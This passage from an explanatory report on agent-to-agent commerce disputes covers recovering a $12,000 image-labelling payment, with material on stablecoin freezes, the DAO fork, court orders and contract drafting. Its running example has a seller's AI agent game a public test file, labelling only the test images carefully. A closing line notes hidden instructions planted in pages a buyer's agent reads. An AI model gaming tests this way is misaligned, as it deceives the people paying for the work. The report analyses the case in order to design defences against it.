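The buyer would then have to prove that only 61.9% of the labels were correct. This would be hard because the test version accepts only plain text, with no files or links, so the jurors could not look at the images. The buyer would report the low accuracy it had found and the seller would report the oracle's 98%. Both figures would be accurate, but for different sets of images. A careful juror would notice this but would still have to trust the buyer's count. The parties could solve the problem by naming an independent labeller in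 advance to check a random sample and report the result to the jury. The jury would then have little left to decide, since a program could compare that result with 95%.

AI jurors that can view images could check the labels directly. This would help with images of bicycles and cars, where the jurors are probably very accurate and few of their errors would matter. It would help less with medical scans or labels that require judgement, since the jurors might make the same mistakes.

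A human arbitrator could inspect a sample, question both companies about the price and the test, and award anything from $0 to $12,000. The buyer needs this if the contract turns out to be unclear, although the fees could use up most of a partial award. Stone's protocol would also let the human panel split the money, but its first version covers only business deals within the United States.

All three alternatives to court need the seller's consent, as Kleros did, and the seller still has no reason to give it. The buyer will therefore probably have to sue in a court with jurisdiction over the seller, and must first identify the company behind the wallet that received the money.

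## Freezing, returning and reversing payments

A buyer who wins a dispute still has to recover the money. Nobody can simply cancel a settled payment on a blockchain, so the buyer has to find someone able and willing to freeze or return the money. This gets harder as the money leaves the smart contract, is converted into another currency and reaches people who know nothing about the dispute.

The table lists the remedies roughly in the order in which they stop being available.

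| Remedy | Who has the power | Speed | Cost to innocent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the contract | Holders of its administrator keys | Minutes after someone notices | Nobody can withdraw |
| Freeze tokens or an account | Stablecoin issuer or exchange | Under an hour at best | Later recipients may lose access to their money |
| Block or move funds on the network | Validators or a council | Hours to days | A small group can override anyone's control of their money |
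| Negotiate a return | The two sides | Days to weeks | Victims lose whatever the taker keeps |
| Obtain a court order | A judge, and someone able to carry it out | Days at best, often months | The order may tie up the wrong person's assets |
| Hard fork | Most of a network's operators and users | About a month for The DAO | The network may split |

Nearly all the evidence comes from thefts of millions of dollars, since nobody rewrites a blockchain over an unpaid invoice.

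### Pausing a contract

Many smart contracts include a pause function, which lets whoever holds the administrator keys stop withdrawals. The programmers have to build it in from the start, and it helps only while the money is still in the contract.

Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, paused its contracts on 22 May 2025 after an attacker took about $223 million. A faulty check for numbers too large for the program to handle had let the attacker deposit almost nothing and receive credit for an enormous sum. Cetus stopped its main pools within about half an hour, too late to prevent the theft. Users could not trade there again for more than two weeks.

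The keys are also a risk. In a private deal, a seller who held them could pause the escrow to delay a refund.

### Freezing stablecoins and exchange accounts

If the money has left the contract as stablecoins, the issuer can still freeze it. Tether and Circle, the two largest issuers, can add an address to a blocklist, which prevents it from sending their tokens. Tether can also destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements to the victim.

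Hackers took about $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, most of it in about 20 minutes. The American authorities blame North Korea. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), drawing on the analytics firm TRM Labs, reports that Tether froze $971.1 million of its tokens 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze another $823 million three minutes later. Together, these freezes covered about 28% of the stolen money. The hackers still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer to freeze them. After further freezes, Binance put the total frozen at more than $2.5 billion, according to Euronews' *Binance confirms major hack with more than $2.5bn frozen* (2026).

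Because issuers can freeze stablecoins, thieves have a strong incentive to exchange them for ether quickly, and whoever sells them the ether may end up with frozen tokens. Daodu (2026) points out in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* that the hackers did not own all the wallets that the issuers froze after the Binance theft.

An exchange can freeze a customer's account and, unlike most issuers, usually knows the customer's name. Davis Polk's *Hong Kong court discharges proprietary injunction against cryptocurrency* describes a case in which a victim told Binance that stolen funds had reached accounts on its exchange. Binance froze the accounts for seven days as a courtesy, which gave the victim some time to go to court.

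Exchanges and issuers have less reason to help in a contract dispute. Freezing the wrong customer's money may expose them to a claim, and the exchange Quoine was held liable for breach of contract after reversing trades on its own authority. Exchanges and issuers will generally want a court order or a police request before they act.

### Action by validators or a council

A network's operators can sometimes block transfers of a currency that has no issuer. On Sui, a transaction needs the approval of validators holding two-thirds of the staked tokens, so validators with just over a third can block it. Within hours of the Cetus theft, enough validators were refusing transactions from the attacker's addresses to freeze about $162 million. The attacker had already moved about $60 million to Ethereum, where Sui's validators could not block transfers.

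A week later, validators holding about 91% of the stake approved a software change that moved the trapped money without the attacker's signature. The money went to a wallet controlled jointly by Cetus, the Sui Foundation and a security firm. Cetus used it, its own reserves and a loan from the foundation to repay most of what its users had lost.

Arbitrum, a network that settles its transactions on Ethereum, gives emergency powers to a Security Council. Any nine of its 12 members can change the network's core contracts immediately. In April 2026 an attacker took about $292 million from KelpDAO, a platform for earning returns on ether, and moved some of it to Arbitrum. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains how the council responded:

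1. It changed the contract that passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum, adding a function that could send a transaction as though another address had signed it.
2. It used the function to move 30,766 ether from the attacker's address to a holding address.
3. It restored the original contract.

The council carried out all three steps together late on 20 April, a day or two after the theft. The ether was worth about $71.1 million, or 24% of the amount stolen, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026).

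People on Arbitrum's forum mostly thanked the council, but several worried about the power it had shown. One of them, Robby Greenfield, pointed out that the same method could be used to impersonate any address, and that nothing limited it to recovering stolen money. Others asked who could request such an action, since the authorities seemed to have requested this one, and what would prevent its use in a less obvious case. They called on the council to publish its criteria.

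Only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release the ether. This check is useful but slow. In early December 2026, more than a month after the Binance theft, token holders were still voting on whether to release 8,426 ether and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens to Binance. The proposal had received 160.6 million votes in favour and met its quorum of 150 million, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026).

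### Negotiated returns

If nobody can seize the money, the victim may have to offer the taker a share of it. Platforms usually call this share a "bug bounty", a term that normally means a reward for reporting a flaw instead of exploiting it.

Under a settlement with Mango Markets' token holders, Avraham Eisenberg returned $67 million of the more than $100 million he had borrowed, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. The platform got this money back within days, far sooner than a court could have ordered. In return, the holders agreed to let him keep the rest and not to pursue criminal charges. But they could not bind prosecutors, who charged him anyway, and the company behind Mango sued him for about $47 million, arguing that it had agreed under duress.

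After the first exploit of Uranium Finance in April 2021, the company let Jonathan Spalletta keep about $386,000 of the $1.4 million he had taken, as a bounty, and recovered the rest. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged that he had extorted this agreement and that the bounty was a sham to help him avoid prosecution. Within three weeks of the first exploit, he had taken another $53.3 million. Investigators seized the cryptocurrency they traced to him, then worth about $31 million, only in February 2025. They also seized collectibles from his home, including a trading card that had cost about $500,000.

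Paying for the return of funds may still be the right choice for users who would otherwise get nothing. But it rewards the taker and encourages others to do the same, and the people who vote for the deal are not always those who lost money. The victim also has little leverage if the taker is anonymous and patient. Cetus offered to let its attacker keep about $6 million in exchange for returning the rest, but the offer failed.

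### Court orders

A court can order someone to hand over or freeze assets, but on a blockchain the order is useful only if that person has the technical power to comply. One example is the recovery through Oasis, a website for managing cryptocurrency loans.

In February 2022 an attacker took about $320 million in ether from Wormhole, a service for moving assets between blockchains, and later used some of it as collateral for loans managed through Oasis. On 16 February 2023, a group of friendly hackers showed Oasis that it could use its administrator keys to take control of the collateral. Five days later, the High Court in London ordered Oasis to recover the assets, which it did. Reportedly, the recovery was worth about $140 million after the loans were repaid, and the money went to Jump Crypto, the trading firm that had covered Wormhole's loss.

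Oasis described the route as a vulnerability it had not previously known about. Its other customers had therefore been trusting the holders of those keys far more than they realised. A court could order Oasis to use the route only because it already existed.

English courts also make orders against "persons unknown", so a victim can begin proceedings before identifying the thief. In *Wilden v Person Unknown* (Vassall-Adams, 2026), a fraudster offered to help a man recover lost assets and then stole about €2.5 million in bitcoin from him. The man sent the money between December 2025 and January 2026, according to the law firm Freshfields, and obtained his first order on 17 March. The order combined a proprietary injunction over the bitcoin he claimed to own, a worldwide freezing order over the thief's other assets, and a disclosure order requiring the exchange to provide information. DLA Piper's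 *Freezing Cryptoassets* (2026) finds a similarly pragmatic approach to jurisdiction in another recent English case, *Smithers v Persons Unknown*.

Hackers took most of Binance's money in 20 minutes, but Binance's court order came about three weeks after the theft. The courts of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre with its own legal system, authorised Binance to freeze up to $6.5 billion in assets worldwide. Malinga (2026) reports in *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto* that a law firm called this potentially the largest publicly known order of its kind. Binance can serve the order by sending a message on the blockchain, and it keeps a "living list" of 26,000 linked wallets, according to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*.

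North Korea will presumably ignore the order, but it is useful because it gives exchanges and other companies a legal reason to refuse the money. The list could also include people who received some of the money innocently, who would then have to explain themselves to a court in Abu Dhabi.

Governments can take ownership of stolen assets as well as freeze them. The FBI had seized or restrained more than $1.2 billion of the stolen assets by 12 November, according to ABC News' *US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* (2026). On 23 November prosecutors began a forfeiture case over more than $1.1 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). These sums probably overlap with the issuers' freezes, so adding them together would overstate the recovery.

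### The DAO and the Ethereum fork

Ethereum's users went further in 2016, when they changed the ledger itself to undo an exploit of The DAO. The DAO, short for decentralised autonomous organisation, was an investment fund without managers. Investors sent ether to a smart contract and received tokens, which they used to vote on what to fund. The fund raised 12.7 million ether from about 11,000 investors, according to bad.technology's *The DAO Hack*. That was worth about $150 million and made up 14% of all ether.

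The fund's terms gave its code priority over any conflicting explanation on its website, which described those explanations as educational only. A written contract for a purchase of this size by a person would not normally give so much weight to something that most buyers could not read.

The flaw was in the procedure for leaving the fund. An investor who disagreed with the others could "split" from it, taking their share of the ether into a new fund called a child DAO. The program moved the share, made a payment to the investor's address and only then reduced the investor's balance. If the address belonged to another smart contract, that contract could respond to the payment by requesting the split again. Because the balance was still unchanged, the program would move the share a second time. An investor with a share of 100 ether could receive 2,000 ether by making 20 requests in total before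 the program reduced the balance.

Programmers had been discussing this kind of flaw for days. On 12 June a founder of Slock.it, the company that wrote most of the code, announced that it put no DAO funds at risk. Junion (2021) recounts in *The DAO hack* that a computer science professor at Cornell was examining the code the next day. On 17 June an attacker used the flaw to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth about $60 million. Someone claiming to be the attacker published a letter arguing that the terms entitled him to the ether, but nobody verified who wrote the letter.

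The attacker could not spend the ether immediately because it was in a child DAO, whose rules prevented withdrawals for about four weeks. This gave others time to debate how to respond.

Friendly hackers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether into child DAOs. This protected it from copycats but did not recover what the attacker already had. They could also have tried to follow him from one child DAO to the next and block his withdrawals, but this might have gone on indefinitely.

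**A soft fork** was the less drastic way to change the network. It would have frozen the money without altering any balances. Miners, who added blocks to Ethereum at the time, would have refused transactions that took ether out of The DAO or the child funds split from it. Szilágyi (2016) explains in *DAO Wars* how miners were to vote. Those in favour would lower the limit on computation per block from 4.7 million units towards 3.14 million, and the freeze would begin if the limit was at or below 4 million when the chain reached block 1,800,000, about six days later. Miners who did not update their software would count as opposed. Once the freeze began, a few approved accounts could retrieve the money for its owners. The freeze would also have trapped the money of investors who had split from the fund honestly, until a later update released it.

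On 28 June, before the vote finished, researchers found that an attacker could flood the network at no cost with transactions that broke the new rule. A miner would have to run a transaction to discover whether it broke the rule, and could not charge for one it then rejected. The developers abandoned the plan.

This left two options, a hard fork or no action. In an informal online poll that weighted votes by the amount of ether behind them, about 87% supported the fork. But the votes represented only about 5.5% of all ether, so the poll is weak evidence of what most owners wanted. Miners and users effectively decided the matter by choosing which software to run. The update accepted the fork by default, so opponents had to add a setting to reject it.

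The fork took effect at block 1,920,000 on 20 July 2016. On the new chain, it moved about 12 million ether, including the attacker's balance and the money the friendly hackers had protected, into a contract from which token holders could claim refunds. Buterin (2016) reports in *Hard Fork Completed* that about 85% of miners followed the new chain and that holders had already received about 4.5 million ether.

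A minority kept the old chain running, and it became Ethereum Classic. The attacker still had 3.6 million coins on that chain. Anyone who had owned ether elsewhere before the fork now had the same amount on both chains. This caused losses, because a transaction signed for one chain was also valid on the other, so a stranger could copy a payment and repeat it there. *The Ethereum Classic Declaration Of Independence* accuses the fork's developers of deliberately leaving out protection against this, at the expense of exchanges and thousands of users.

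The fork returned the money without settling whether the attacker had been entitled to it. No court had ruled that the terms were unenforceable or that the exploit was theft. People who thought the terms should bind everyone could move to Ethereum Classic, but few did, and its currency is now worth a small fraction of what ether is worth.

### The argument over reversals

Supporters of intervention argue that most victims could not have found the flaw that cost them their savings. They also point out that if validators can stop a thief but don't, the thief keeps the money, and calling this neutrality does not help the people who lost it. Banks, card companies and courts all correct mistakes, so supporters find it odd to treat a blockchain's inability to do so as a virtue.

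Opponents worry about who will use the power next. The *Declaration* defends immutability and fungibility as essential to a blockchain. Immutability means that nobody can undo a valid transaction, and fungibility means that every coin is worth the same, whatever its history. A majority that can cancel a thief's balance can also cancel a dissident's, and if a coin's value depends on its history, a shop has to investigate every payment it receives. Once people know that such a power exists, they also demand its use. The court order to Oasis came five days after the company learned what its keys could do.

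There is only limited evidence for the fear that one rescue leads to many. Ethereum's users refused to fork after an accident in 2017 locked more than 500,000 ether in wallets made by the company Parity. They refused again in 2025, when hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. A hard fork needs the cooperation of so many people that they will rarely agree to one. A council of 12 can act far more easily, which makes its rules more important.

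Those refusals raise another objection, that rescue may depend on who the victims are. The DAO's investors held 14% of all ether, and many of the people deciding on the fork had money in the fund or knew someone who did. Parity's customers had lost far less of the supply, and the network did not restore their funds. The cases differed in other ways too, including that Ethereum was only a year old in 2016. But it is hard to call a system just if it rescues people only when enough other users are affected.

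The best compromise is probably to let a small group freeze money briefly but not decide who owns it. A court or a wider vote can correct a mistaken freeze more easily than a mistaken transfer, although a business that cannot pay its staff for a month may fail before the freeze is lifted. The network should publish in advance who can request a freeze, what evidence they need and when it expires. Unlike Oasis's customers, users can then decide whether to accept those terms.

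This power should probably be limited to theft. A council can recognise the sudden loss of $292 million within hours, but blockchain records don't show whether a seller's labels were good enough.

### How card chargebacks differ

In a card dispute, the seller's bank takes the disputed amount from the seller or pays it itself, so usually nobody has to freeze or trace the original money. This works because the banks and sellers have signed contracts that permit it, and because the seller's bank checked the seller's identity before accepting its business. The buyer usually has around 120 days to complain, whereas a stablecoin issuer has only minutes in which it can usefully act.

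Sellers bear the cost of this protection through dispute fees and through disputes they lose but should have won, including those where a customer falsely denies receiving the goods. They presumably pass on part of this cost in their prices, so honest buyers pay for it too. Blockchain payments attract sellers because they are irreversible, which also makes them dangerous for buyers.

The card networks have started to accept purchases by agents, but their dispute rules are based on the assumption that a person decided to buy. Mastercard and the bank Santander completed a live agent payment in Europe in March 2026, and Visa expanded its programme for agent payments in April. According to The Paypers, Chargebacks911, an American company that manages disputes for merchants, warns that the industry has largely failed to settle who is liable when such a purchase goes wrong. The company also expects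 more false alarms, because fraud detection systems look for human habits and agents behave more methodically. It recommends recording an agent's permissions when the user grants them and logging what the agent does throughout the purchase. Chargebacks911 sells software for this, so it has an interest in making the problem look large.

The gap exists for disputes about authority, such as the one over the unwanted shirt. It should be smaller for disputes about quality, because whether goods match their description does not depend on who ordered them.

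### Recovering $12,000

The buyer in the labelling deal paid by escrow and discovered the problem after the money had left escrow, so it is too late to pause the contract, even if someone had the power to do so. No council or validators will intervene in a dispute about image labels, and a hard fork is out of the question.

Freezing the seller's stablecoins would be technically as easy as freezing the Binance hackers'. But the seller is not a thief, and the issuer has no reason to decide what "labelled" means in someone else's contract. The buyer would need a court order, which would probably cost more than it could recover. An English court normally requires anyone seeking a freezing order to promise to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. In the Hong Kong case, the victim also had to promise to cover Binance's costs of disclosing information. A proprietary claim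 is also weaker here because the buyer paid under a valid contract.

Negotiation is therefore the most realistic remedy. Suppose both companies think the buyer has a 70% chance of winning $4,180 in court, and that a claim would cost each of them $1,500. The buyer can expect to gain

0.7 × $4,180 − $1,500 = $1,426,

and the seller to lose

0.7 × $4,180 + $1,500 = $4,426.

Any payment between these two amounts would leave both parties better off than going to court. The seller could also offer to redo the 9,500 images outside the test file, which may cost it less than a refund and be worth more to the buyer.

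This bargain depends on a credible threat to sue. If the buyer has only a one-in-three chance of collecting what a court awards, its expected recovery falls to about $975, which is less than the cost of the claim. A seller who realises this has little reason to pay. The buyer should not threaten to go to the police instead, because the seller probably committed no crime and demanding money under such a threat can itself be extortion.

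The buyer's chance of recovering its money therefore depends mostly on whether it knows who the seller is. If it knows only an anonymous wallet address, it will probably recover nothing, even with a strong case. If the seller is a registered company with a bank account, the buyer can bring a small claim and enforce the judgment against that account, wherever the original $12,000 has gone.

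## Writing terms before the agents deal

The buyer in the labelling deal could have avoided most of its difficulties by setting better terms before it paid. Those terms would have cost a few hundred dollars, while every remedy afterwards was slow, uncertain or worth less than the loss. A company can also write its standard terms once and give them to its agent as a template, which spreads the cost over many deals.

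### Which record prevails

The Law Commission has published a list of issues for parties to a smart contract to settle in advance. According to DLA Piper's (2022) summary, the list includes whether the code defines the parties' obligations or only performs them, and which version prevails if a term appears in both code and words.

Giving priority to the code suits a deal that is only a calculation, such as a swap of two tokens, because both sides know their final position as soon as the program has run. The danger is that if the code has a bug, both sides are still bound by the result.

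Giving the text priority over the code protects a party from bugs it could not realistically have found. But the program will still make the payment, so the clause should also state who repays the money and by when. Terms in English also give a court more scope to add implied terms. In *Smart Contracts* (2022), the barrister Jack Castle expects judges to have little scope to do this when a contract is written in code.

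For most purchases of services, the text should probably prevail over the code, except for calculations that the parties expressly leave to the program. The text should also identify the exact version of the program, for example by its digital fingerprint. None of this would have helped the labelling buyer, whose text and code agreed.

### A stated purpose

A short purpose clause would have helped, such as "The test estimates the accuracy of all 10,000 labels. The seller will label every image by the same process." A judge could use the first sentence to interpret the test. The second is more valuable because it creates a duty, which the seller's agent would have broken by taking care only with the 500 test images.

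Comments in the code can serve the same end, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes.

A buyer may later argue that a statement of purpose is an extra guarantee. A drafter can reduce this risk by tying the purpose to one term and leaving out general aims such as "high quality".

### A limit on gains from obvious errors

A party that relies on the law of mistake usually has to prove what the other side knew. Castle reads the Law Commission as recommending that English judges follow the majority in *Quoine*, which would make that knowledge hard to prove when two programs have dealt with each other. A contract term that sets a numerical limit avoids the need for this proof, as the stock exchanges' rules on erroneous trades do.

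An order for image labels has no market price to compare with, but the deal supplies its own reference points. One clause could require the seller to return anything more than 10% above the last price both agents confirmed. Another could deal with poor work. If an independent count within 30 days found fewer than 9,000 correct labels, the price would fall to

$12,000 × (correct labels ÷ 9,500).

With 6,190 correct labels, the seller would keep about $7,820 and return about $4,180, which is what a court might have awarded for breach.

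The drawback is that the seller's loss jumps at the threshold. A seller with 9,000 correct labels keeps the full price, while one with 8,999 loses about $633. Removing the threshold would fix this, but the parties could then argue over every small shortfall.

### Testing the work after delivery

Keeping the test file secret is the obvious repair, but a secret file can leak, and a seller that takes several orders from the same buyer may work out what is in it. It is safer to choose the test images only after the seller has finished. A test of 200 images could work like this:

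1. Before work starts, each side gives the contract a secret number in sealed form.
2. The seller encrypts each label separately and delivers all 10,000, so that it can't change any of them later.
3. Both sides open their numbers, and the program combines them to pick 200 images at random. A side that refuses to open its number loses the test.
4. The seller unlocks those 200 labels. An independent labeller, who has not seen them, labels the same images.
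5. If at least 190 match, the seller passes and unlocks the rest.

The encryption protects the seller, since otherwise a buyer could collect a refund after a failed test and use the labels anyway.

If the independent labeller makes no mistakes, the binomial distribution gives a seller's chance of passing. In the table below, a retest is a second random sample of 200 from the same labels.

| True accuracy | Passes the first test | Passes with one retest allowed |
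|---|---|---|
| 97% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 95% | 58% | 83% |
| 92% | 7% | 13% |
| 61.9% | Almost never | Almost never |

The seller in the original deal would have had no realistic chance of passing. But an honest seller with 97% accuracy would also fail one delivery in 25. If a failure meant a full refund, that seller would lose an average of $480 per deal and would have to charge about $12,500 to compensate. Allowing one retest reduces the average loss to about $19. The seller must not correct only the images it has seen fail, because that would turn the sample into another public test file.

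A seller whose labels are exactly 95% accurate fails the first test 42% of the time, so in practice a seller needs about 97% accuracy to pass. A buyer that needs only 95% should lower the pass mark to avoid paying for extra accuracy.

The independent labeller also makes mistakes. If 2% of the reference labels are wrong, an honest seller's chance of passing the first test falls from 96% to about 60%. The seller should therefore be able to send disputed images to a second labeller. At the contract rate of $1.20 per image, each test costs about $240, and careful checking would cost more.

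### How long to hold the money

A longer holding period gives the buyer more time to find problems but keeps the seller waiting. If the seller's cost of borrowing is *r* a year, holding $12,000 for *d* days costs it

$12,000 × *r* × *d* ÷ 365.

| Seller's annual cost of borrowing | 7 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $12 | $49 |
| 10% | $23 | $99 |
| 20% | $46 | $197 |

At 10%, the extra 23 days cost about $76. They are worth it if at least one deal in 55 has a $4,180 shortfall that the buyer would discover only during those days. After a good random test, such shortfalls should be rare, so seven days is probably enough here. Thirty days makes more sense for work whose faults appear only in use.

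For a small seller, cash flow may matter more than interest. A seller that completes one such deal a week has $12,000 tied up at any time under a seven-day hold, and about $51,000 under a 30-day hold. As a compromise, the contract could release most of the price after seven days and hold back $4,200, roughly the size of a likely claim, until day 30. At 10% annual interest, holding back that amount costs the seller about $35.

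However long the period is, the program needs a function that pauses the countdown when a complaint is made, because no human tribunal is likely to rule within a week. Castle advises all parties to insist on code that can be stopped. The buyer should post a small deposit when it complains, because otherwise it could delay payment at no cost.

### Who decides, and who holds the keys

The parties should name a forum, whether a court, an arbitrator or one of the juries described earlier, and write the question it will answer. They should also make sure the forum can move the money.

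The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Digital Dispute Resolution Rules* (2021) are unusual in covering this expressly. The taskforce is a group of lawyers and technical experts that promotes the use of English law for digital assets. Parties adopt its rules by including one sentence in their contract or code. To start a dispute, a claimant sends a notice of claim, and the other side has three days to respond. The Society for Computers and Law, a British charity, appoints one or more arbitrators, who must do their best to decide within 30 days. Cases at the London Court of International Arbitration take an average of 16 months, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys.

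Under rule 11, the arbitrators may operate, modify, sign or cancel a digital asset relevant to the dispute, using any key available to them. They may also order a party to do so. In the labelling deal, an arbitrator with a key to the escrow could send the buyer its refund directly, so the buyer would not have to enforce a judgment.

The arbitrator can't use this power without the key, and the society appoints the arbitrator only after a dispute begins, so the escrow needs a way to accept an arbitrator's key later. One solution is an escrow that requires two of three keys. The buyer and the seller each hold one, and a custodian keeps the third for whoever the society appoints. The parties then have to trust the custodian not to side with one of them.

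Rule 4 makes the result of an "automatic dispute resolution process" binding, including a decision by an artificial intelligence agent that the system carries out directly. The scoring oracle is probably not such a process, because it reports a score before any dispute exists, but a seller could argue that it is. The contract should therefore state that a score is evidence and not a decision.

Under rule 13, parties who have agreed to anonymity can reveal their identities only to the tribunal, which may disclose them if necessary to enforce an award. But they provide these details only once a claim has started, and a dishonest seller may never respond. Before sending any money, a buyer should have a third party verify and store the seller's identity.

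The rules also let parties send a factual issue to an expert, such as whether 190 of the 200 labels matched. A dispute over what "labelled" means is better suited to an arbitrator. The taskforce points out that the New York Convention does not cover expert decisions. Parties cannot appeal on a point of law, which saves time but leaves them bound by an arbitrator's misreading of the contract.

### Recording the terms with the Legal Context Protocol

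Good terms are of little use if nobody can prove which version the agents accepted. The American Arbitration Association and Integra Ledger, a blockchain company, launched the Legal Context Protocol on 24 June 2026 to provide that proof. The protocol's document, *The Standard*, requires only that a service put a small file at a fixed location on its website, with a link to a downloadable copy of its terms.

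With the optional parts included, a purchase works as follows, according to the worked example in the Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A*:

1. The buyer's agent fetches the file and downloads the terms.
2. It calculates the document's fingerprint and compares this with the one the seller has published.
3. It checks the terms against its principal's policy, which may list acceptable countries, methods of dispute resolution and spending limits.
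4. If the amount is above a limit, a person reviews the terms and approves or refuses them.
5. The agent signs the fingerprint together with the main details of the deal and the time.
6. The seller checks the signature and returns a receipt with the same fingerprint, and both sides keep copies.

Just before it pays, the agent should check the fingerprint again in the seller's final offer, in case the terms have changed. In a later dispute, either side can recalculate the fingerprint from its own copy. This record shows what the seller offered, which is separate from the mandate showing what the buyer allowed its agent to do.

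PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes the protocol as halting high-value purchases until a person signs off. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes it as an audit trail that does not block or slow a deal. Both descriptions can be accurate if the buyer's policy causes the pause, as it does in the worked example. That policy requires approval above $10,000, so it would have paused the $12,000 labelling deal. A person reading the terms might have asked whether the test file was public.

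The fingerprint alone would not have helped the buyer, because it would have proved only that the buyer's agent accepted the weak test, which was never in doubt. The Association acknowledges that the protocol does not make an agreement enforceable. The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* also notes that no binding authority settles whether an agent that buys from a service without signing has accepted the published terms for its principal.

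The protocol has prominent backers. *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (Cejvan, 2026) reproduces a press release that lists Google, IBM, Circle, Wayfair and UiPath among the founding contributors, along with seven blockchain organisations and several identity and infrastructure providers. But none of the contributors quoted in the release said that they already used the protocol for their own transactions.

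Four Pillars, a cryptocurrency research company, points out that OpenAI, Stripe and Coinbase, which are behind major protocols for agent payments and shopping, are not on the list. They could add similar features to their own systems. Sellers also have little immediate reason to adopt the standard, since nobody penalises them for ignoring it and it benefits them only in a dispute. However, publishing one file takes almost no effort.

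The parties should keep more records than this protocol requires, including the agents' messages and internal logs, because a claim of mistake may depend on them. Some logs will contain trade secrets, so a fair clause would require each side to store its own logs privately, record a cryptographic fingerprint of them when the deal closes, and produce them only to the tribunal. The clause could also let the tribunal count a missing log against the party that lost it. English law generally allows six years for a contract claim, so 30 days would be too short a time to keep the logs.

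### The labelling deal redrafted

| Choice | Original deal | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Which record prevails | Not stated | Text, except for counting the test score |
| Purpose | Not stated | Test estimates overall accuracy; same process for every image |
| Limit on gains | None | Lower price if a count within 30 days finds fewer than 9,000 correct labels |
| Test | 95% on a public file of 500 | 190 of 200 drawn after delivery, with one retest |
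| Holding period | None after the score | 7 days after the seller unlocks the labels, longer if the buyer complains |
| Who decides | Not stated | An expert on the count; an arbitrator on everything else |
| Records | Whatever each side kept | Signed terms, messages and private logs |

For an honest seller, the extra costs are about $273 per deal, or 2.3% of the price: $240 for the first test, $10 on average for the retest and $23 for the delay at a 10% cost of borrowing. If the only benefit were avoiding a $4,180 loss, the new terms would pay for themselves when at least one deal in 15 would otherwise go wrong this way. The true threshold is probably lower, because the buyer also avoids legal fees and checking 10,000 images. For a $200 order, the $240 test would cost more than the order itself, and the buyer would do better to start with a small order and watch the results.

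### What drafting cannot prevent

A seller can still exploit whatever the test leaves out. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 images show ambulances and the seller labels all of them "van" but gets everything else right. The seller's accuracy is 97%, so it passes the first test 96% of the time, even if the buyer wanted the labels to teach a car to give way to ambulances. The buyer could require a separate test for ambulances, but only if it thought of this before the deal.

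Some promises are also impossible to check. A seller can agree not to keep copies of the images or train its own models on them, and the buyer may never learn that the seller broke the agreement. A buyer that gets a refund after unlocking the labels can promise to delete them but keep using them.

A labeller who earns $240 for deciding a $12,000 payment is also cheap to bribe. Choosing the labeller at random after delivery makes bribery harder, but a seller could register many labellers of its own. The contract doesn't bind outsiders, so it cannot stop a thief from stealing a key or hiding instructions in a page that the buyer's agent reads.

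Finally, a seller that fails one buyer's test can open a new wallet and offer its labels to the next buyer, who may still be using a public file.
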